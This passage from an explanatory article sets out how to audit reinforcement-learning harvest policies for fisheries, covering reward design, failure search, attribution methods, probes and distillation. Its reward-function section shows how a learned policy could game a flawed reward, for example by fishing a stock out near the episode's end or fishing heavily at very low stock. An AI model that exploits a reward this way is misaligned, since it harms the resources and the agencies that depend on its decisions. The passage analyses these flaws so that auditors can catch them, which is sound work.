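To check whether the result depended on their choice of parameters, the researchers also perturbed the parameters at random, with standard deviations of up to 20%, and trained a new network for each perturbed model. The networks still outperformed constant escapement, which is good evidence that the training method works across a range of fisheries. But an agency would have only one network, trained on one set of estimates, and the test doesn't show how that network performs when the estimates are wrong.

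### What 3,825 points show

To see the shape of the Model 4 policy, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues queried it on three grids. The first had 51 values of X, from 0 to 1, combined with five values each of Y and Z. The second and third gave the 51 values to Y and Z in turn. The total is

3 × (51 × 5 × 5) = 3,825 points,

about 3% of the full grid. (The caption to one of their plots gives 100 values instead of 51, which would make it 7,500.) They took the five values from the range that each species usually occupied in simulated episodes.

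The plots show a policy close to constant escapement. Fishing on both X and Y starts above a threshold, but each threshold depends on the other species. The harvest rate for X at a given stock size changes with Z, and the harvest rate for Y tends to be lower when X is high. Neither would happen under a true constant-escapement rule. A fishery scientist could dispute this description.

In each grid, however, only one species leaves its usual range, so none of the 3,825 points has two species at unusual levels together. The plots can't show what happens when X and Y both crash, which is when a manager would most want to know. If each usual range covered half of the possible values, the sampling scheme would miss half of all combinations. Under the same assumption, with 20 species it would miss 99.998% of them and still need about 2 × 10¹⁶ queries.

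### Heavy fishing when few fish are left

The single-species policy of Model 1 has one input, so the researchers could plot all of it by evaluating it at 101 stock sizes. Most of the plot looks like the textbook rule, with a wide band below the threshold where the policy allows no fishing. But at some very low stock sizes, it allows heavy fishing.

The researchers think this behaviour is left over from early training. A barely trained policy often drives the stock close to extinction, and when a collapse is coming anyway, catching the remaining fish raises the score. After a few rounds of training, near-extinctions became extremely rare, so the policy no longer got the experience that could have corrected those actions. The researchers consider the no-fishing band just below the threshold most important. That is reasonable if the aim is a high score, since the stock seldom falls below the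 band under this policy. But the policy would not satisfy a statute that bans fishing below a limit, because it could still fish heavily if the stock fell that far, when the stock would most need protection.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues found another oddity at the bottom of the range. They trained a policy to protect an ecosystem that can tip from a good state into a bad one as its environment worsens. The policy chooses how much conservation work to fund, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. It spends nothing when the ecosystem is far from the tipping point, spends heavily close to it, and keeps spending after the ecosystem has tipped, but stops when the ecosystem is nearly dead. Only three of 100 simulated runs reached that state. The researchers attribute this last behaviour to the high cost of a rescue, so in this case the odd action may be the best one under the reward.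 They also noticed kinks in the policy's curve and expect such quirks to be common wherever they barely affect the reward.

An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by running the simulator many times from the bad state, both with the policy in control and with a sensible alternative, such as closing the fishery for a few years first. If the alternative earns a higher return, the policy was undertrained there. If it earns less, the reward favors the policy's behavior, and more training won't fix it.

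A further complication with the published plots is that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues based their interpretation on a smoothed version of the policy. The raw network's actions were noisy, so they fitted a smooth surface through the queried points using Gaussian process regression. They also scored this surface as a separate policy. It differs from the raw network, although both beat the older rules in Model 4. In Model 1, smoothing turned the network's scattered points of heavy fishing into a harvest rate that rises as the stock falls below a certain level.

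An audit report therefore has to state whether the agency will deploy the network or the smoothed surface. If the agency deploys the smoothed surface, the network's stray points no longer matter. If it deploys the network, the smooth plots describe a surrogate, and somebody has to measure how far the two differ, especially near closure limits, where smoothing tends to blur abrupt changes in the policy.

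### Why the reward comes first

Before running any of these queries, an auditor should read the reward function. It is usually a few lines long, and it tells the auditor which strange actions to expect. In the fishery study, the reward is the biomass caught, minus a penalty if any species nearly goes extinct:

penalty = 100/t, where t is the year of the collapse.

The penalty for a collapse is 10 in year 10, 1 in year 100, and 0.5 in year 200. A conservation agency would hardly regard an extinction as a tenth as bad because it came 90 years later.

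In an invented example, one policy catches 0.10 a year for 200 years and never causes a collapse, so it scores 20. Another catches 0.22 a year for 100 years and then wipes out a species, so it scores 22 − 1 = 21. A training algorithm that found the second policy would have worked correctly, and no amount of querying would reveal an error in the network, because the error is in the reward formula.

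A collapse also ends the episode, which forfeits all later catches. At 0.10 a year, a collapse in year 100 forfeits 10, ten times the explicit penalty. For most of the episode, the loss of future catches therefore protects the fish more than the conservation term does, but this protection runs out near the end. Suppose X and Y together hold 1.2 units of biomass in year 195. Catching all of it adds 1.2 to the reward, but incurs a penalty of about 0.5 and forfeits about 0.5 in later catches, so fishing the stocks out gives a higher total reward. The network in the study doesn't receive the year as an input, so it can't time its fishing this way. A policy that did receive the year could, and *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* lists episode length among the details that learned policies overfit to.

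The formula also affects whether heavy fishing at low stock makes sense. If a stock of 0.08 will collapse this year whatever the manager does, catching it adds profit without increasing the penalty, as the researchers suggest. If closing the fishery would delay the collapse by a year, the better choice depends on when the collapse would occur. Delaying it from year 10 to year 11 reduces the penalty by 0.91, far more than the 0.08 left to catch. Delaying it from year 100 to year 101 reduces the penalty by only 0.01, so catching the remaining fish gives the higher reward.

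An auditor can use the reward to choose which states to query. This reward treats predator populations of 0.06 and 0.6 the same, except through their effect on future catches and collapses, so states just above 0.05 are worth checking closely. It also does not penalize fishing effort, so the policy has no incentive to avoid sending the fleet out for a tiny catch.

### Searching for failures

Software testers have developed more efficient ways to look for failures than querying the policy at random. They usually pick a starting state, run the policy in the simulator for a whole episode and check whether the episode ends badly.

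Random testing is a slow way to find failures in well-trained policies because they rarely fail. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained policies for four standard tasks, including control of a simulated humanoid robot whose starting pose has 47 variables. Each policy failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. Random testing needed an average of 492 to 2,177 tests to find a first failure, depending on the task. The paper's method spreads tests evenly over the possible starting states but begins with those that look hardest from the task description, such as a pole that is already tilting fast. It needed an average of 63 to 525 tests. On a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, however, a rival method needed 96 tests and the paper's method needed 444.

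For a fishery, an auditor can easily guess that the hard starting conditions are little prey, few predators and slow growth. The auditor also has to make sure that a failure was avoidable. Lin and colleagues checked that a competent policy could pass the most difficult tests. A stock that starts at 0.06 may fall below 0.05 even without fishing, so each test needs a companion run with no fishing.

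When episodes are slow to simulate, a tester can train a second model to predict which starts will fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained this model on the log of episodes that a developer accumulates while training the policy, then ran only the 50 most suspicious starts in the real simulator. On a car-parking task with 24 variables, the best version found an average of 14.5 failures not already in the log, compared with 0.5 for 50 random starts. This method could help with a large ecosystem model, but an auditor hardly needs it for a three-equation fishery model, which runs very fast.

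A training log offered as a test record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly describes earlier versions of the policy. When Xu and colleagues repeated logged episodes with the finished policy, between 2% and 10% of the results changed, depending on the task, including both failures that became passes and passes that became failures.

Some of these methods also make an assumption that doesn't hold in ecosystems. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes a tester that doesn't need access to a policy's weights, which would suit an agency buying a proprietary system, but the method assumes that both the policy and its environment are deterministic. In a fishery with random breeding success, the same starting state can lead to collapse in one run and not in the next. The auditor has to run each starting state perhaps 100 times and look for unusually high failure rates, which multiplies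 the computation needed for the search by the same factor.

### When the same observation gives different actions

The same query can get different answers, and one reason is that many policies choose actions at random. The fishery study trained its network with a program called Ray and PPO, an algorithm that learns a probability for each action. In *Inconsistent actions from Algorithm.compute_single_action*, a Ray user, doug57, entered the same observation ten times and got one action six times and another four times. A reply to hridayns in *Explorative action or not?* explains that PPO in Ray draws its actions at random by default, and that changing one setting makes it always choose the most likely one.

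Changing that setting changes the policy, and Ray's documentation warns that the best policy may be stochastic. The auditor has to find out which setting the agency will use and test the policy under it. If the policy has a 2% chance of opening a fishery that should be closed, a single query will probably miss the problem, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 149 queries. Reading the probabilities directly from the network is quicker. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues attribute the noise in their raw policy to randomness in training, but randomly sampled actions would look much the same on a plot, and they don't say which setting they used.

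Memory is the other reason. A *recurrent* network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates after every observation and uses in its next decision. To query such a policy through Ray, the auditor has to supply the hidden state along with the observation. The same survey reading can therefore lead to different catches, often for good reason. An estimate of 250 tonnes calls for more caution after readings of 400 and 320 than after 150 and 200. When surveys are noisy, earlier readings also help show whether a low one is an error.

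To audit a policy with memory, the auditor has to query it with histories of readings. A policy that receives one biomass reading a year but remembers the last ten needs as many queries for a full grid as a policy with ten inputs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Setting the hidden state by hand doesn't avoid this problem, because most combinations of its values would never arise from a real series of surveys. It is more practical to replay actual survey records, change one year at a time and see how long the change affects the catch. A rule such as "no harvest below 200 tonnes" has to hold after every history, so the auditor should test a reading of 190 tonnes after a long run of good years, when a policy with memory is most likely to treat it as an error.

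Restarting the software can clear a recurrent policy's memory, called its hidden state, and the policy may then set a different quota for the same survey reading. The agency therefore has to save the hidden state each year with the survey data. Otherwise an auditor who has the exact weights and reading still can't reproduce the quota.

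## Finding which inputs and internal units drive a decision

Once an auditor can reproduce a quota, the next step is to find out which readings led to it. Suppose a network receives survey biomass, mean fish weight and predator abundance, and sets a quota of 120 tonnes. Several methods can calculate each reading's attribution, or how much it contributed to the quota, and they can give different results for the same network and quota.

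### Gradients and perturbations

A gradient is the rate at which the action changes when one input changes slightly:

gradient score of input i = ∂π(o) / ∂oᵢ

An auditor could estimate the quota's sensitivity to the biomass reading by raising that reading from 620 to 621 tonnes, leaving the other readings alone, and measuring the change in the quota. Standard software computes this sensitivity exactly for every input at once. When the input is an image, each pixel gets a score, and a plot of the scores is a *saliency map*.

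Gradients depend on the units of the inputs. In a hypothetical case, the quota rises by 0.4 tonnes per tonne of biomass and by 80 tonnes per kilogram of mean weight, which makes weight look 200 times as important. But if biomass typically varies by 150 tonnes and mean weight by 0.1 kilograms, typical variation in biomass changes the quota by 60 tonnes, and typical variation in weight changes it by 8 tonnes.

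Thresholds cause a worse problem for gradients. With a target of 500 tonnes, the one-line rule allows no catch when the stock is 480 tonnes. It would also allow none at 479 or 481 tonnes, so the gradient of catch with respect to biomass is zero, even though low biomass is the only reason the fishery is closed.

*Perturbation* methods make a bigger change. They replace an input with a neutral value and record how much the action changes. Researchers have greyed out or blurred small patches of game screens, or painted over whole objects in the background colour. A neutral value is harder to choose for a survey reading because a biomass of zero means extinction, so the auditor would probably use a long-run average.

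Replacing one input at a time misses the influence of redundant inputs. Suppose a policy closes the fishery if either of two surveys shows a low stock, and this year both do. The fishery stays closed whichever reading the auditor replaces, so both surveys score zero even though their readings caused the closure.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value avoids this by removing the inputs in every possible combination. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them make a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

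In a policy, the inputs take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the action to expect when only the inputs in the set C are known. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the action when input i becomes known in addition to those in C. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The formula therefore amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each one makes.

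Here are invented numbers for the quota of 120 tonnes:

| Known readings | Expected quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Biomass | 96 |
| Weight | 66 |
| Predators | 54 |
| Biomass and weight | 120 |
| Biomass and predators | 84 |
| Weight and predators | 66 |
| All three | 120 |

Three inputs have six orderings. In the first ordering below, biomass raises the expected quota from 60 to 96, weight raises it from 96 to 120, and predators leave it at 120.

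| Order of revealing | Biomass | Weight | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass, weight, predators | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| Biomass, predators, weight | 36 | 36 | −12 |
| Weight, biomass, predators | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Weight, predators, biomass | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Predators, biomass, weight | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| Predators, weight, biomass | 54 | 12 | −6 |
| **Average** | **44** | **20** | **−4** |

The three averages add up to 60 tonnes, the difference between this year's quota and the quota expected with no readings. Removing one reading at a time from the full set would have given 54, 36 and 0 tonnes, which add up to 90 instead of 60.

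Shapley proved that this is the only way to share the difference that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the whole difference. Two inputs that always make the same change must get the same score, and an input that never changes anything must get zero. When two games are added together, their scores must add too. However, the proof takes v as given, and most disputes about these attributions are about v.

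The scores also measure only departures from the policy's own average. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) calculated Shapley values for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, and the scores were negligible for an agent that took the same action throughout the recorded games. Similarly, if a policy takes 60% of the stock every year whatever the survey finds, every survey reading would get a score of zero, even though that harvest rate might be ruinous.

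### Hiding a reading that depends on the others

A network needs a full set of inputs, so we can't compute v(C) by leaving one out. The easy method is to replace the missing input with values from other years, as if the inputs were independent.

Suppose a survey reports the number of fish, their mean weight and their biomass, which it calculates by multiplying the first two. This year it finds 1.2 million fish averaging 0.5 kilograms, or 600 tonnes. To hide the mean weight from the network, the auditor replaces it with another year's value, 1 kilogram. The inputs now describe 1.2 million fish that average 1 kilogram but weigh 600 tonnes in total, which is impossible. The network will still return a quota, but it was never trained on inputs like these, so the resulting score partly reflects behaviour that real survey data would never produce.

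Beechey and colleagues prefer to average only over states that the policy visits and that match the known readings. Under this *conditional* method, hiding the weight changes nothing if the number and biomass are known, because they determine the weight. However, an input can get credit even if the policy doesn't use it. For example, if a policy reads only the biomass, and neither number nor weight alone helps to predict its quota, biomass gets two thirds of the credit and number and weight get a sixth each, because together they determine the biomass.

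Some researchers prefer the independent method because it always gives an unused input a score of zero. Beechey and colleagues reply that networks tend to use every input to some degree, so unused inputs are rare. Both methods are useful in an audit because conditional scores describe what information the quota reflects, while independent scores come closer to showing which inputs the network reads. Two consultants could correctly report different Shapley values for the same quota, so the auditor needs to know which method each used.

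The conditional method is also hard to apply to real-valued readings. Two simulated years almost never have exactly the same biomass, so there may be no matching states to average over, and the analyst has to build a statistical model of which readings occur together. Beechey and colleagues define their scores for continuous actions such as quotas, but give no worked example because of this difficulty.

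### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The same paper separates three things that an attribution can explain. Its example is a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but a left turn also reaches the destination by an equally long route. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for arriving.

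A *behaviour* attribution explains the action. The car always turns right at the first junction, but would turn right half the time if it could not read the sign, so the sign accounts for 0.5 of the probability. The conditional method assigns 0.25 each to direction and distance, because either one is enough to tell the two junctions apart.

An *outcome* attribution explains the return. At the first junction both routes earn 8 points, so direction and distance score zero, even though the sign determined which way the car went. At the second junction a car that reads the sign earns 9 points and one that guesses earns 4 on average, so the sign is worth 5 points. Direction gets all 5 if the car uses only direction, and direction and distance get 2.5 each if the car can use either.

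A *prediction* attribution explains an observer's estimate of the return. For example, an observer estimating how soon the car will arrive would use the distance, even if the car's policy does not use it.

In a fishery, these correspond to why the quota is 400 tonnes this year, how much the survey contributes to the catch over the coming decades, and why the agency's forecast of that catch is so high. An attribution for one of these is poor evidence about the others. The outcome score is computed by hiding the reading only in the state under study, and the policy sees everything afterwards. A fishery can often recover from one badly chosen quota, so a survey that matters a lot over 50 years may get a tiny score in any single year. *BXRL* (2026) describes a version that hides the reading in every state, which fits the question of whether the survey is worth paying for.

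*BXRL* also points out that an input can be central to how the system works and still score zero if knowing it would not lead to better decisions. For example, water temperature might control how fast the fish grow, but if the best quota were the same in warm and cold years, temperature would get no credit for the return.

### The cost of exact scores

With 20 inputs, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of known readings. If each set requires averaging over 10,000 simulated states, explaining one quota takes about 10 billion runs of the network, or nearly three hours at a million runs per second. Each extra input doubles the time, so 36 inputs would take about 22 years.

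Using a random sample of orderings takes much less computation. With 20 inputs, 128 orderings involve fewer than 2,700 sets, which take under half a minute at the same speed. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot policies, tested this on artificial problems small enough for exact calculation. With 128 orderings, the average error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true ranking stayed above 0.89. Those figures apply to the small number of inputs in its tests. An auditor with more inputs can draw a second sample to see whether the scores change.

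Sampling has to start again for every decision. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that trains networks to produce the scores. The first network learns v by predicting the policy's action probabilities from states in which an impossible value replaces some of the inputs. It can't tell apart states that differ only in the hidden inputs, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the definition of v in the conditional method. A second network learns to output scores that reproduce those averages, and a final correction makes the scores sum to the required total. Outcome attributions need a further network to estimate returns. After training, one pass through the score network produces the scores for any decision.

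Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. This bound is loose because a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, and the eight inputs' scores for an action probability add up to at most 1.

The method's training time scales well to larger problems. On versions of the game with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. Nobody can check the accuracy of the scores at that size, but in one example with 36 inputs they looked sensible, with no credit assigned to the empty rows of the board or to an early guess that later ones had made redundant. A variant that replaces the first network with random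 samples halved the total training time in the small game and was more accurate.

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside a policy that was still learning. Errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, unless the explanation networks received at least ten updates for each policy update. An agency that retrains its policy after each survey therefore has to retrain the explanation too. They also found that scores learned from the policy's old training log were less accurate than scores from fresh runs, even after a statistical correction. Their experiments covered only discrete actions, and they describe continuous states as an open problem, so their results do not yet cover most fisheries.

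### Moving the tunnel

A correctly calculated score can still lead people to a wrong conclusion about the policy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experiments.

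Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps were bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel wherever it appears on the screen. But when they moved the bricks sideways inside the game, the saliency did not follow. It was weaker when they shifted the tunnel to the left and stronger when they shifted it to the right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

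The test shows that the inference from the map is wrong, but it does not establish whether the agent aims at tunnels. Determining that would require measuring where the ball goes.

A second experiment measured performance in Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse by varying amounts, often because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way as in a normal game. The saliency map correctly highlighted an input that mattered, but its brightness did not show how much the input mattered. One possible explanation is that the agent used the score to find its place in a memorised route, since the game is deterministic. A fishery network that receives the year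 as an input could do something similar if its simulator always replayed the same sequence of good and bad years.

The third experiment tested human observers' impression that enemies near the player were more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

These experiments show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can be wrong and that a simple experiment can reveal the error. They cover only two games and one training algorithm, so they don't establish how often saliency maps mislead.

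### Same behaviour, different rankings

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, December 2025) examines whether policies that behave identically can still have different attributions. The Rashomon effect is the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well.

The researchers used one environment, in which a taxi has to deliver passengers on a grid before it runs out of fuel. The policy receives ten inputs, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the passenger's destination, and chooses among six actions. They calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the random starting weights. Then they compared the networks exactly using a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. Of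 the 100 networks, 82 always completed the five jobs and behaved identically.

Gradient scores ranked the ten inputs differently in many of those 82 networks. In one group, fuel came second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while in another the vertical position came second, fuel third and the horizontal position fourth. But in all 21 rankings that the paper prints, the same four inputs fill the top four places, and whether a passenger is on board comes fifth.

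An input called "done" always ranks first. It apparently marks the end of an episode, and if so, it never changes while the taxi still has decisions to make. It can still rank first by gradient, because a gradient measures how the network would respond if the input changed, even if it never does.

The different rankings need not be errors. The 82 networks agree in every state they can reach, but a gradient also depends on how a network behaves just outside those states, where they are free to differ. The researchers then made the task longer for five of the networks, which took them into new territory:

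| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The percentages are the probabilities of finishing every job. None of the five networks could finish nine jobs. A majority vote among them worked for up to seven jobs and failed at eight. So the networks did differ, but Gross and colleagues leave for future work whether the rankings could have predicted which one would fail first.

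An agency that must state its reasons could retrain its network with a new random seed, get exactly the same quotas, and have to publish a different explanation. An attribution describes one particular network, so the agency needs to file it with that network's weights.

### Using attributions to choose experiments

Attributions are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. An auditor can't carefully test every combination of 20 inputs, but can test the three or four inputs that score highest. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim follow a fixed form, stating what is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. The claim is testable because it specifies a behaviour.

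Suppose predator abundance scores highly in years when a network allows little fishing. Written out, the claim would be that the network has learned to recognise a shortage of predators and cuts the quota in response, which keeps the predators from dying out. An auditor could test it in four steps:

1. Take 100 simulated years from different runs, halve the number of predators in each and leave the fish stocks alone. If the quotas hardly change, the claim is wrong.
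2. Make a similar change to something with a low score. If the quotas move just as much, the scores are a poor guide to this network.
3. Run the altered fisheries forward for 50 years, once with the real predator reading and once with an average one in its place. If the predators survive equally often, the network's response does not protect them.
4. Repeat the first step at unusually low fish stocks, where the network had the least training.

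The auditor has to make the change inside the simulator, so that the simulated survey produces readings that agree with one another. Making every fish heavier, for example, raises both the mean weight and the biomass. The auditor therefore cannot test the effect of weight with number and biomass held fixed, but weight cannot change alone in a real fishery either. The auditor can also put the simulator into a state that would never arise, such as plentiful predators with nothing to eat, and should discard those cases.

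Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would not suit repeated interventions on recurrent networks, because earlier changes stay in the memory. For these networks, it is safer to make one change per run and compare the run with an unaltered copy that has the same random shocks.

An experiment that fails to find the cause of a decision is still useful. If it shows that none of the high-scoring inputs caused a network to close the fishery, the auditor has learned that the official explanation is wrong, which may matter more than finding the right one.

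### Which units fire together

Attributions relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Other methods examine its hidden units, each of which produces a number, called its *activation*, for every observation.

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, drew networks of units whose activations rise and fall together. They ran a taxi policy through a chosen set of states and connected each pair of units by a line with the weight

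W = correlation between the two units' activations over those states.

They then applied PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It ranks a unit highly if the unit has strong connections to other high-ranking units. They used another algorithm to look for clusters of units more strongly connected to each other than to the rest.

In the two-job task, which involved 206 states, the highest-ranking inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. When the researchers cut the connections from those inputs, the chance of success fell from 100% to 25%, as if the taxi were picking one of the four possible destinations at random. In the one-job task, which involved 12 states, the top inputs were fuel, the horizontal position of the destination and the number of jobs done. Cutting their connections reduced the chance of success to zero. The clusters for the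 two tasks overlapped by about 97%, so both tasks used largely the same parts of the network.

Cutting the connections is a real intervention, but the one-job result is hard to interpret. The first passenger always has the same destination, so that input can't help the taxi choose between actions. Cutting it can still do damage because the rest of the network depends on the usual value and now receives nothing, which is the impossible-state problem again. Twelve states are also very few for a correlation. Two unrelated series of 12 random numbers have a correlation above 0.58 or below -0.58 about 5% of the time, and a network with hundreds of units has tens of thousands of pairs. Gross and Spieker would have made a stronger case by also cutting some low-ranking inputs and showing that the taxi still arrived.

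### Probes and plans

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something meaningful from a network's activations. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), probes have become one of the most widely used tools for this kind of work. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. For each square of the board, they used probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board itself. This comparison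 is essential because, if both had done equally well, the probes might have computed the answer themselves instead of decoding it from the network's activations.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route, which amounts to a plan. The plans improved when Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting. To test whether the network follows these plans, they built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' own patterns to the activations to make the network represent the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

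| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans help to determine the moves, though the 56.2% in the first layer is less impressive when compared with the 31.5% for random patterns. The puzzles were also simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that on standard hard levels the effect appears only with a more precise way of editing the activations.

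In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Particular channels of the network's memory hold the planned moves, and the weights between them extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it. Few analyses have come this close to reading a learned policy as an algorithm, and this one took several research papers on a single game whose rules are fully known.

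### Robots and continuous control

A quota or a motor command can take any value in a range, whereas Sokoban has only four moves. In September 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* noted that researchers had done relatively little mechanistic interpretability work on robots. Several studies have appeared since.

*SleepWalking* (2026) applied probes to policies for legged robots that walk without seeing the ground. It scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. In the second hidden layer, probes recovered the true direction of gravity relative to the body with an R² of 0.85 in a four-legged robot and 0.69 in a humanoid. The probes recovered the policy's own reconstruction of the terrain better than the actual terrain. In the four-legged robot, R² was negative for one feature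 of the actual terrain, the edge of a step, meaning the probe did worse than guessing the average.

A network that manages a fishery can't observe the fish stock directly, much like a robot that can't see the ground. If a probe recovers the network's estimate of the stock but not the true stock, its decisions may be reasonable given a wrong estimate, and the auditor should look for the fault in the survey or the simulator. Only a simulator can provide the true stock for this comparison.

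*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studied a policy that makes a simulated two-legged cheetah run. The policy's behaviour divides into interpretable phases that repeat in a roughly regular cycle. The walleye network that fished in short bursts might have similar phases. An auditor could look for activations that change just before a burst begins.

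Single units are often hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to untangle them. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W and b terms are learned weights and biases. Training minimises

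‖ĥ − h‖² + β · (sum of the features)

so that the reconstruction is accurate and uses few features at a time. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest features instead of adding the second term. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a game-playing agent, adds a third term that rewards features from which the agent's action scores can be predicted. This makes sense for an audit, because a feature can help to reconstruct the activations without having anything to do with the decision.

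Most of the robot studies that use this method concern vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Many of these models learn mainly by imitating human demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to policies that learned by trial and error. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 robot runs, keeping the 64 largest feature values at each step, to look for features associated with success or failure. Chance is a serious rival explanation for any association found this way, because about 100 of the features would pass a test at the usual 5% level even if none had any connection with failure.

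*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) holds a suspect feature at a fixed value while the robot runs, to check that the feature affects the policy's actions. An auditor should expect the same test from anyone who claims to have found the "overfishing feature" of a harvest policy.

Internal methods may be unnecessary for a small policy. The three-species fishery network has only three inputs and 128 hidden units, so direct queries are quicker and easier to interpret. Internal methods are more useful when a policy has a memory. In the walleye simulations, for instance, the survey gear misses most young fish, but a recurrent network might infer a strong breeding year from the pattern of earlier readings. An auditor could train one probe to predict the number of young fish from the network's memory and another to predict it from the readings alone.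 If the first probe did better, the auditor would then edit the memory to represent a poor breeding year and check whether the quota changes.

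## Replacing the network with a policy people can read

Understanding a network can require probing it and editing its memory, so an agency may prefer a policy that people can read directly. A developer can train a simple policy to imitate the network, a method called *distillation*, or search for a good simple policy without training a network first.

Many studies use a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. An invented tree for a fishery might read:

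- If estimated biomass is below 200 tonnes, catch nothing.
- Otherwise, if the mean fish weighs less than 0.4 kilograms, catch 5% of the stock.
- Otherwise, if biomass is below 500 tonnes, catch 10%.
- Otherwise, catch 25%.

This tree has seven nodes, of which three are questions and four are endings, called leaves. Anyone can work out the year's catch from it in a few seconds, so its *simulatability* is high. The path to a leaf also gives the agency a reason for the quota, which American administrative law requires it to put on record. The path doesn't explain why the limit is 200 tonnes rather than 250.

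### Copying a network into a tree

The obvious way to distil a network is to record its decisions and fit a tree to them. This tends to fail because the tree soon makes a small mistake, which leads to states the network never visited, and the tree has no examples to follow there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER that collects examples in the states the tree actually reaches. Each round has four steps:

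1. Run the latest tree in the simulator and record the states it visits. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of those states, and add the answers to a growing set of examples.
3. Draw a training sample from the set, picking each state s with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the return the network would earn from s, and the minimum is the action value of the worst available action.
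4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, the developer keeps the tree that performed best. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each to imitate a network that plays the video game Pong.

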